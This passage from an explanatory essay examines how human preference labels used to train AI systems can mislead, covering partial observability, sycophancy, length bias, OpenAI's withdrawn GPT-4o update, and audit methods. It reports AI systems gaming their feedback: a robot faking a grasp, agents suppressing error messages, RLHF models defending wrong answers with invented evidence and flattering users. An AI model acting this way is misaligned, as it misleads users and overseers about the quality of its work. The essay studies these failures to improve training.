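TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark made up of questions that invite common misconceptions, has had the same problem. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), TurnTrout shows that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. That version still contains clues, since 25% of its true answers begin with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones.

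### A hand in front of a ball

Labels can also be wrong because raters cannot see everything they need to judge. OpenAI reported the best-known example in 2017, from early research on learning from human feedback. People watched clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, and chose the better clip. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look like it was grasping the object.

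The instructions were clear, and the raters were competent and described what they saw correctly. The fault was in the format, because a real grasp and a hovering hand look the same from that camera angle. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The same reasoning applies whenever raters see only part of what happened, which researchers call partial observability. Raters have to fill in the rest, and they score the outcome they think is likely:

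inferred value = sum over possible events of (probability the rater gives the event, having seen the evidence) × (value of the event)

Comparisons then reveal the values that raters infer, and training raises those inferred values. Suppose an AI agent installs software and raters see only its log. A working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and 70% of installations work. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed installation leaves an empty log, and raters think an empty log means success 90% of the time.

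| What the agent does | True average value | Average value raters infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports errors | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Suppresses errors | 0.70 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 |

Training favours suppressing error messages even though this doesn't make anything work better. If raters knew that an empty log from this agent always meant failure, suppressing them would have no advantage, so the result depends on what raters believe about the agent.

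Raters who see only part of an agent's work can also reward it for wasting effort on proving that it succeeded. Suppose an installation works every time, and is worth 1 to users if it is silent but 0.9 if it comes with a long, distracting report. If raters trust a silent installation only 80% of the time, they will score it at 0.8 and the one with the report at 0.9. The agent will learn to write the report, even though users would be better off without it.

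A developer who knew exactly what raters see and assume could sometimes work backwards to the true values. A single ambiguous picture of the robot gives one equation with two unknowns, the value of a real grasp and the value of a fake one. Pictures from other angles add equations, but if all the pictures come from the same angle, the developer needs another source of information.

### Training that persuades

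Raters can read a chatbot's whole response and still not know whether it is right, because they lack the time, skill or documents to check it. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested what RLHF does under these conditions, using programming problems and questions about long passages. The correct answers were known but hidden from the raters, who had three to ten minutes to judge each response.

After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programming problems. On the passages, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read, and some faulty programs passed the raters' tests.

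The researchers could detect this only because they had the correct answers. A developer with only the ratings would have seen approval rise and concluded that the model was improving. Because the raters had limited time, the format was probably largely responsible, and longer sessions or better checking tools might reduce the effect. More expert raters might also help, but only as long as they can verify the model's work.

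Length is simpler for raters to reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a rater may prefer a longer response because it seems more helpful, or reward a confident answer that is wrong. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the measured improvement from ordinary RLHF. The judges of that improvement may also have favoured length.

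Longer responses often contain more information, so preferring them is not always an error. A rater who wants detail and a rater who takes length as a sign of effort will choose the same responses. Developers could distinguish these raters by pairing a response with a copy padded with words that add no content. They could also tell raters how to treat padding. If raters are told only to pick the better response, the instructions are at least partly at fault when they favor longer ones.

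Raters also reward agreement. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's comparison data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. People sometimes preferred a well-written response that supported a user's mistake to a correct one. AI researchers call such flattery or excessive agreement sycophancy. One cause is that the person who wrote the message often judges the responses. An outside rater would have less reason to enjoy the agreement, but might know less about what the user needed.

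### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy became a public problem when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

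During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores responses with a weighted mix of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removed the thumbs signal alone.

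| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert staff using the model | Some said it felt slightly off, or worried about its tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update because of the results of its user trials, and later called that the wrong decision. These trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Those measures are similar to the signal OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on them. Only the expert testers provided a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the user results.

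Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version over the following day or so. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early-testing phase and give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

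According to that diagnosis, the format is at fault. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how users feel about a response when they read it, before they have acted on the advice. The choice of raters also matters, because the people rating the responses were the ones being flattered. Asking the same users a month later would address the timing, although people can remain pleased with bad advice.

### Finding out what a dataset rewards

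Researchers found length bias and sycophancy by testing for them specifically. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require researchers to choose a bias to test for in advance. It represents the difference between the two responses in each pair as a list of numbers, then uses a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express that difference through a few recurring features. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

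The researchers applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features captured about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LM Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
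| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

The figures are correlations, so raters may appear to prefer or reject a feature when they are responding to something else that comes with it. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to cover a wide range of values, raters tended to reject answers with environmental advice, probably because those answers went off topic. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A dislike of environmental advice itself seems less likely, since three-quarters of the raters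 place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to mark down sustainability in questions where it matters. The fault is in the choice of prompts, as the raters and the instructions seem fine.

Similarly, raters for HH-RLHF may have wanted an answer where one was possible, but a model can satisfy them by never admitting doubt.

The method also shows, before anyone labels a dataset, which preferences the labels could reveal. If both responses in every pair share a quality, raters' choices can't show whether people like it. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed raters to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content. A developer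 would learn little about values from PRISM's responses, however many people rated them.

Movva and colleagues also ran something close to a partial-input test. Giving their method the prompt as well as the responses did not improve its predictions, and they suggest this is because responses usually reveal what the user asked. As with SNLI, this does not show that the raters ignored the prompt, or that a reward model trained on the full data would ignore it.

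The datasets often record conflicting preferences. Informal language makes a response more likely to be preferred on LM Arena but less likely on PRISM. HH-RLHF raters mostly preferred responses that refused unethical requests, while LM Arena users voted heavily against refusals. Developers who combine these datasets recreate the problem of pooled raters, because a single label then covers opposite judgments.

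Models sometimes refuse reasonable requests, but that doesn't explain all the votes against refusals. Where the feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found correct refusals of toxic requests, paired with responses that often contained unsafe content. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Its scores on other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

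LM Arena's votes also determine a public ranking of models. Reversing the same kind of label moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Reversing a label replaces the user's judgment with the researcher's. The original votes accurately recorded that users disliked not getting what they asked for, which is useful to a developer studying user satisfaction. If the target is how a model should respond to a dangerous request, the problem is the choice of raters, because the person who made the request is poorly placed to judge the refusal. The instructions given to raters also affect what their votes measure. LM Arena lets visitors vote by whatever standard they like, whereas some of the HH-RLHF raters were told to judge which response was more harmful.

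## Why the problems went unnoticed

Researchers exposed some of these problems within three years but took decades to expose others. The table gives the year each data format came into use, the year a version of the argument against it first became public, and what has happened since.

| Data format | Came into use | Problem shown | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions asked once | 1930s | 1964 | Researchers still disagree about the cause |
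| Three-answer happiness question | 1972 | 2014 | Averages remain common |
| Goals inferred from behaviour | 2000 | 2000 | Researchers add assumptions to pick one goal |
| Choices between invented candidates, summarised by the AMCE | 2014 | 2019 | The AMCE remains standard |
| Sentences written for a given label (SNLI) | 2015 | 2018 | Partial-input tests became common |
| The Moral Machine's two-way choices | 2016 | 2020 | The website's researchers released slider data that allow "equal" |
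| Medical cost as a stand-in for illness | By 2013 | 2019 | The manufacturer tested a better label |
| Anonymous comparisons for RLHF | 2017 for simulated robots, 2022 for chatbots | 2023 | One pooled reward model remains standard |

Ng and Russell described the problem in the third row in the same paper that introduced the method, so it did not go unnoticed. The list is also biased because it contains only problems that somebody eventually found.

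Demonstrating a problem often did little to change practice. Abramson and colleagues' criticism of the average marginal component effect (AMCE) was in circulation by 2019 and was published in August 2022. Of the 61 conjoint articles that Ganter reviewed, 7 date from 2015 to 2017, 27 from 2018 to 2020, and 27 from 2021 or were still awaiting publication. Only two avoided the AMCE, and both appeared in 2015. Some of the later studies were probably under way before the criticism circulated, but that no longer explains use of the AMCE. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), which examines whether AI agents can replace human participants in conjoint experiments, still calls the AMCE the key quantity of interest. Defenders of the AMCE would say that this is correct for studies of vote shares.

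### Tests that repeated the question

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data, counting how often it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes this as the most common test and says it is unlikely to reveal conflicts between the people whose answers the developers combined.

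Response A wins 57.4% of comparisons in both the divided and united populations described earlier. A reward model that scores A above B will therefore predict about 57.4% of the held-back clicks correctly in either population, and no model could do better. The developer would reasonably conclude that training had worked, even though B has the higher average value in the divided population.

Low accuracy didn't look alarming either. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models typically agree with people about 60% to 75% of the time. A developer who assumes all raters want the same thing will attribute the remaining disagreement to careless clicking.

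Developers also tested whether the reward model produced a better chatbot, but they usually judged the chatbot by asking people to compare its responses with another model's. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, led with the finding that raters preferred its responses to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. The improvement was real, but it was measured with the same kind of comparison that had trained the model. Outsiders could seldom run a different test because companies rarely released their reward models.

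Some symptoms also had an innocent explanation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda scoring can make a chatbot seem like a "safe average" even if nobody trained it to be cautious. A developer who had also trained the chatbot for safety would have had little reason to suspect Borda scoring.

Developers described their tests in print, which is direct evidence that the tests were circular. We infer that circular testing delayed the discovery of the problems, and other cases support this inference. The hospital software looked accurate until researchers compared its scores with diagnoses, and SNLI looked sound until researchers deleted the captions. Circular testing explains less about why the Borda result went unnoticed, because finding it required a proof and no new data.

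### Datasets without names

The public version of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparison dataset, contains pairs of conversations and shows which one in each pair the rater chose, but it doesn't identify the rater. Nobody outside the company can therefore use it to check whether one person's choices are consistent with each other.

OpenAI disclosed the disagreement in 2022, when it reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That figure would result if all raters preferred the same response but picked the other by mistake 16% of the time. It would also result if 84% of raters always preferred one response and 16% always preferred the other. Telling these apart requires asking raters the same questions more than once and recording who gave each answer.

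*Distributional Preference Learning* could measure the effect of pooling HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons only because Anthropic had released the two sets separately.

However, missing rater identities better explain why outsiders overlooked the problems than why developers did. A company that pays its raters normally knows who gave which answer. Lambert and colleagues say that developers sometimes adjust for differences between raters but do not always document how. Identities make a check possible only if someone thinks of doing it. Conjoint researchers normally keep a record of each respondent's choices, but many still described the AMCE as a measure of what voters prefer.

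### From lifted weights to chatbots

Paired comparison began as a way to study the senses. In the 1850s and 1860s, the German physicist Gustav Fechner lifted pairs of weights thousands of times and recorded which felt heavier. The answers came from one person, and anyone could check them with a set of scales.

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone applied paired comparison to qualities that no instrument could measure, such as the seriousness of crimes. He distinguished between one person judging the same pair many times and many people judging it once each. The second case required a further assumption about how judgments vary between people. Bradley and Terry published their simpler formula in 1952.

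In the 1970s, marketing researchers began asking customers to choose between or rank product descriptions. They wanted to know which customers would buy what, so they recorded each customer's answers. By the mid-1990s, their statistical methods could estimate each customer's preferences, using other customers' answers to fill gaps in that customer's own.

Political scientists adopted the questionnaire but mostly did not adopt the marketing models. In 2014, *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, introduced the AMCE, which was attractive because researchers can estimate it without assuming any formula for how people choose. The two articles in Ganter's list that did not use the AMCE relied on a model more common in marketing.

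AI researchers adopted the formula without the individual records. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons in 2017, most of the tasks were simulated robotics and video games with a known score, so they could check whether the agents also scored well. Conversation has no such score. Lambert and colleagues consider the move from such tasks to language the main source of risk. The mathematics of reinforcement learning grew out of engineering problems in which designers can specify the best result exactly, such as using the least energy. The optimisation methods stayed much the same when researchers applied them to language, but there was no longer a clear goal.

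Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had known since 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but Lambert and colleagues found little mention of that work in papers on RLHF. They attribute this mainly to the path engineers took in developing a method that ran reliably.

They also separate assumptions, which have support in some academic theory, from "presumptions", which are common practices. Two of the presumptions are that pairs of responses are a suitable basis for learning human values and that a single model can represent many people's preferences. The most direct evidence that researchers held such beliefs is a passage they quote from a 2018 paper, in which Leike and colleagues write that the approach doesn't depend on any particular ethical or social framework, "provided we can supply enough feedback". Read literally, this treats an identification problem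 as a shortage of data.

Some developers saw part of the problem. The InstructGPT paper said that its method fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general. It also warned that following the average rater could be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority. Written records show that earlier users of paired comparison had safeguards that RLHF lacked, but we can only infer whether AI developers forgot those safeguards or decided that they could manage without them.

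### Results already in print

In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) showed how hard it can be to recover separate groups from pooled rankings. They studied a population of several groups, each with its own scores for the options. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to full rankings. In this model, a person picks a favourite from all the options, then from those that remain, and so on. With two groups and no more than three options, even unlimited full rankings do not always determine the groups' sizes and scores, but with four options they do. In general, determining them for k groups requires at least 2k options.

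A follow-up, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), proved that shorter answers can also work. With two groups and at least four options, having people rank their top three is enough, and so is having them choose a favourite from every set of two, three and four options.

RLHF moved towards collecting simpler answers from raters over the same period. In an early language-model project in 2019, OpenAI's raters picked the best of four responses, but its next major project used pairs. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses, and the developers converted each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, which the Bradley–Terry formula treats as separate comparisons, without accounting for the fact that they came from one person.

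The theorems do not apply directly to chatbots because they give every option its own score, whereas a reward model uses the text of a response and can learn from similar responses to other prompts. But the theorems were a published warning that the number of options and the form of the answer affect what can be learned from pooled data.

The Borda result appeared separately in two fields. Abramson and colleagues proved a version for candidate-choice surveys, and *Distributional Preference Learning* later proved one for reward models, in December 2023, without citing their paper. It cites Zhao and colleagues' work on mixtures once, in a list of theoretical research, and credits Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014. Later alignment papers, including *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), trace the RLHF result to *Distributional Preference Learning*.

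Because of this separation, the two fields have repeated an argument. *Jackpot!* uses an example with the same pattern as the five raters' rankings of responses A, B and C, and calls the Borda result counterintuitive. Political scientists had already debated whether a similar gap between the AMCE and the majority's view was a defect or the result of a sensible way of averaging.

Distance between disciplines is only part of the explanation, because Rajkumar and Agarwal's paper and Zhao and colleagues' paper both appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences for the people who build these systems. It also seems that too few people who knew about voting rules were looking at RLHF. Once enough of them did, they found the connection quickly. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a "slew"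 of independent papers connecting voting theory with RLHF, most of them from the first months of 2024, and cites nine.

The reference lists are direct evidence that the fields worked separately. Whether earlier contact between them would have changed practice is much less certain, because developers have continued to pool comparisons since 2023.

### Little credit for work on data

"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", a 2021 paper by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google, reports interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States who worked in areas such as health and conservation. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes damage later in a project. Interviewees described data work as slow, poorly rewarded and less prestigious than building models.

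These interviews are direct evidence about incentives, but they did not focus on RLHF. Many of the cascades came from ordinary faults, such as poor documentation or equipment that recorded inaccurate data. Better pay and more prestige might have reduced those faults without leading anyone to ask whether even a perfect set of comparisons could reveal average value.

Audits of published papers address that question more directly. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) began with four influential papers on alignment and collected 576 papers that cited them. They kept 94 that treated values as a central topic and read each one with a list of questions.

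| Finding | Share of papers | How often readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The second finding is therefore more reliable than the first. Readers can easily disagree about whether a loose description counts as describing values. Smart and colleagues also openly criticise the field's reliance on economic theory, and this may have affected what they accepted as a definition. But they discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which should have favoured papers that explained the term.

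The audit's figures on raters are less reliable. It reports that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who rated responses, but also that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. Agreement on this question was also very low (kappa = 0.06). The audit supports the general complaint that papers report too little about their raters, but not a precise percentage.

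Missing definitions matter because, if a paper uses "values" and "preferences" interchangeably, readers have no target to compare with the fitted scores.

Still, poor incentives for data work cannot fully explain why the problems went unnoticed. Survey researchers have spent careers studying question wording and response error and can publish that work in their field's journals, yet they have argued since 1964 about what unstable answers mean.

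### Cheap and good enough

Perhaps developers did not look harder because they had little reason to. Pairwise comparisons are quick to collect, and training on them made chatbots noticeably more useful. In many comparisons, one response is clearly better, and most ways of combining people's answers give the same result.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical version of this defence. RLHF works well in practice, even though its scoring rule can fail to put first a response that beats every other response by majority vote. Xiao and colleagues argue that the usual proofs of this failure assume many people judge each pair, while developers normally pay for one judgment, so each pair's recorded win rate is either 0% or 100%. They prove that if one response wins all its recorded comparisons in such data, the fitted scores will put it first.

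The proof is about the recorded answers, which can differ from what most people want. Take the earlier example of five raters, in which A beats B and C by 60% to 40% and everyone prefers B to C. Suppose that a different rater, picked at random, judges each pair:

| Recorded result | Chance | Response with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 36% | A |
| B beats A and C | 40% | B |
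| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 24% | Three-way tie |

The majority's favourite, A, comes first only 36% of the time. The theorem holds in every row because only one person judged each pair, and that person's choice counts as the "majority". If similar sets of responses recur across thousands of prompts, the reward model will learn from all of those clicks together, and the 60% and 100% win rates will reappear, along with the Borda order, which puts B first.

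Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majority rule "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of hiring a second rater. They recommend that developers who collect several judgments of each pair train on the majority vote, which would put A first in the example.

A developer could also keep the Borda rule deliberately, because reward models work with error-prone estimates of what people want and Borda tends to tolerate such errors. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng et al., 2019) studied systems that predict how individuals would vote and then combine the predictions. It proved that Borda's result is likely to survive errors in those predictions, whereas rules that always follow pairwise majorities lack this robustness. For example, if support for A over B falls from 51% to 49%, the majority winner of that pair changes, but A's Borda score hardly moves.

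How much average value it might cost depends on how reliably people pick the response they value more. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit on Borda's distortion, the ratio of the best available average value to the value Borda delivers. It assumes unlimited data and Bradley–Terry choices with the sharpness shown:

| Sharpness | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Highest possible distortion | Share of the available value guaranteed |
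|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.17 | 85% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.72 | 58% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 6.42 | 16% |

Borda is guaranteed to do well when people choose very erratically, because win rates then rise almost in proportion to the strength of people's preferences. The guarantee is weak when people choose reliably. Actual losses could be much smaller than the guarantee allows, though a drift penalty could make them larger.

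The "good enough" explanation therefore has direct support on cost and some theoretical support on quality. Its weak point is that most of the evidence for RLHF's success comes from people comparing responses. This shows that people prefer the trained chatbots to the untrained ones, but it doesn't show how close the chatbots come to the best developers could have achieved with other data. The published record also contains little sign that developers weighed that gap against the cost of asking a second question.

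Visible failures prompted changes, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But when a different response would have served users better, they never see that response, so they don't know to complain.

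## An audit in order, with its costs and limits

Somebody has to look for these faults deliberately. The table lists the checks roughly in order, starting with those that need only pen and paper. The costs are rough estimates.

| Step | Data needed | Rough cost | Sign of failure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the target as a formula, then write what the software computes | A description of the pipeline | Hours | The formulas differ, or nobody can write the first one | Bad answers fed into a correct formula |
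| Search for two populations with different targets and the same data | The data format and the assumptions about how people choose | Days | One believable pair | Pairs that nobody thinks of |
| Simulate raters with known preferences and run the pipeline on their answers | The pipeline's code | Days, plus computing | The preferences that come out differ from those that went in | Ways of choosing that the simulation leaves out |
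| Keep a code for each rater and repeat some questions | Linked answers, including repeats | 1–2% more answers | People contradict each other far more than themselves, or contradict themselves almost half the time | Steady answers to a misread question |
| Give a random subset of raters options such as "equal" and "can't decide" | Random assignment | Fewer decisive answers | Many people use the new options | What people mean by "equal" |
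| Run partial-input and surface-feature tests | Items and labels | Days | A model predicts the label without the part that should matter | Clues that lie in a combination of parts |
| Compare the label with an outcome measured another way | A second measure for some items | Almost nothing if records exist, months if not | The two disagree in a pattern | Faults that both measures share |
| Report how far the conclusion moves under plausible assumptions | A defensible range for each assumption | Days | The conclusion reverses within the range | Assumptions left off the list |

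Repeating questions and adding answer options have to happen while the developer is still collecting data. An auditor who arrives later can do the rest of the audit.

### From formula to simulation

Suppose a developer has thousands of anonymous choices between two responses, and A wins 57.4% of them. The developer wants to know which response people value more on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two formulas are

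target = average over people of (value of A − value of B)

computed = log(A's share of choices / B's share of choices) / sharpness

With the earlier sharpness of 5, the second formula gives log(57.4 / 42.6) / 5, or +0.06. That is correct for the united population, but in the divided population B is ahead by 0.09 on average.

A simulation shows what the developer's own software does with such people, a check psychologists call parameter recovery. The researcher picks the hidden quantities, simulates people who have them, analyses the simulated answers as usual and checks whether the analysis recovers the same quantities. In an example from *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a simulated person learns at a rate of 0.2, so the fitted rate should be close to 0.2. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise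 researchers to do this before they run an experiment, when they can still change its design.

Another version starts from real people. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, which studies the Implicit Association Test, describes fitting a model to people's responses, simulating new responses from the fitted values, fitting the model again and comparing the two sets of values. On the developer's data, this version would pass for the wrong reason. The Bradley–Terry model has only one set of scores, so every rater it simulates shares them, and the software will recover them correctly. The auditor has to simulate people who break the model's assumptions too:

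| Simulated raters | True average gap | Gap the software returns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone values A 0.06 more | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 70% value A 0.3 more, 30% value B 1.0 more | −0.09 | +0.06 |

Shirali and colleagues ran a larger simulation with texts from HH-RLHF. They replaced the raters with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and mid-length text, respectively. A reward model trained on the anonymous answers agreed with the true average in 89.6% of test pairs. DPO, which uses no reward model, agreed in 67.4%. They then redrew the groups' answers to each pair until all three agreed, and used the agreed answer as the label. This raised agreement to 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for DPO.

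Whether 89.6% is good enough depends on the consequences of the errors, so the auditor should choose a pass mark before running the simulation. The simulation can also test how well models recover the spread of rewards as well as their average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this by simulating ten votes on each pair from rewards whose average and spread are known.

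### How many people to ask twice

To find out which population is real, the developer can ask people about A and B twice and count how many choose A both times. The united population predicts 33.0% and the divided one 46.8%. The number of people required is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.330 and p₁ is 0.468. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the divided population if it is the real one. Filling in the numbers,

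n = (1.96 × 0.470 + 0.84 × 0.499)² / 0.138² = 1.34² / 0.138² ≈ 95

The calculation treats the overall win rate of 57.4% as known, which is reasonable when the developer already has thousands of single answers. If the win rate were unknown, a high share of people choosing A twice might only mean that A is popular. Counting contradictions would need fewer people, about 25, because the two predictions, 48.9% and 21.3%, are twice as far apart as those for choosing A twice.

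The extra answers are cheap. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report paying raters $28 to $90 an hour. If each comparison takes three minutes, getting a second answer on 95 of them would cost about $130 to $430.

That answers the question for only one pair of responses, and a dataset may contain a hundred thousand. Spreading the repeats over many questions shows how consistent people are in general, but little about any one question. Decisions about single questions can take far more data. Saravanan and colleagues prove how many answers guarantee the right choice between averaging disagreement away, personalising and asking a better question. With the settings they simulated and a 95% guarantee, their formulas require about 36,000 single answers, 9,100 pairs of repeated answers and 570 answers with an abstain option, all for one question.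 Those numbers cover the worst case, and their simulations usually reached the right choice with 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds.

### Why remembered answers spoil the test

The calculation assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on their first. Suppose instead that everyone in the united population slightly prefers A, and that about 57% of them remember their first answer and repeat it. Then 46.8% choose A twice, 21% contradict themselves and 32% choose B twice. These figures match the divided population's, so the developer would wrongly conclude that people have lasting differences.

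Even if only a quarter of people repeat themselves from memory, a test on 95 people will wrongly reject the hypothesis of a united population about 24% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Asking more people raises that rate, because the bias stays the same while the random error shrinks.

It helps to wait before asking people to repeat their judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same AI responses, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The scale included "about the same", so this figure isn't directly comparable with those from the forced choices above. Because judgments of "slightly better" proved unstable, the study tested its models only on judgments of "much better". This makes the labels more reliable but excludes mild preferences from the test.

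*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also reversed the order of the two responses on the second showing, which stops people from simply clicking the same side. People rated how similar the two responses were, and gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 repeats. To catch careless raters, the study included pairs of identical responses, which should receive the top similarity score and did in 46 of 48 cases. A rater can pass that check and still remember an earlier answer, so an auditor might also vary the delay between showings. If people contradict themselves more after a week than after an hour, memory is probably affecting the early repeats, although some people may have changed their minds.

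### Adding options, then reporting a range

Even a well-timed repeat doesn't show whether someone wanted to choose. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), raters compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one had called a tie and the other had picked an answer. A forced choice would have recorded some of these cases as agreement and others as opposite preferences. The study left out one of its six raters for agreeing less with the rest, which could have removed a considered minority view.

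Everyone in that study had the tie option. Giving it to only a random subset, as Bigman and Gray did with "treat equally" in their driverless-car surveys, also shows how similar people answer without it.

If the repeats show that the developer's population is divided, the average gap is still uncertain, as the earlier examples showed, so the developer should publish a range. For a win rate of 57.4%, it depends heavily on the sharpness:

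| Sharpness | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Possible average gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | +0.11 to +0.25 |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.09 to +0.33 |
| 10 | 99.995% | −0.22 to +0.42 |

Below a sharpness of about 3.3, A must be ahead. At that level, people choose a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 about 3.6% of the time. The developer could look for evidence by adding comparisons between an excellent response and a useless one. Some of the errors would be misclicks, though, which reveal little about how people choose between two good responses.

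Shirali and colleagues used the Pew surveys to test a different assumption, about how often each answer appears in the simulated comparisons. Varying these frequencies changed the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

### What linked answers add

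Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries that keeps each rater's answers together. Their comparison with two older datasets shows how much the public record can differ:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Answers linked to raters | No | Yes | Yes |
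| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Ten raters make 45 pairs, so the 2,582 shared prompts contain at least 116,000 cases of two people judging the same responses. An auditor can use these cases to measure how often people disagree, and can use a typical rater's 67 answers to check whether that person's tastes carry over from one prompt to another. Movva and colleagues found that tastes do carry over to some extent, since giving each rater separate weights for subjective features improved predictions of that rater's choices.

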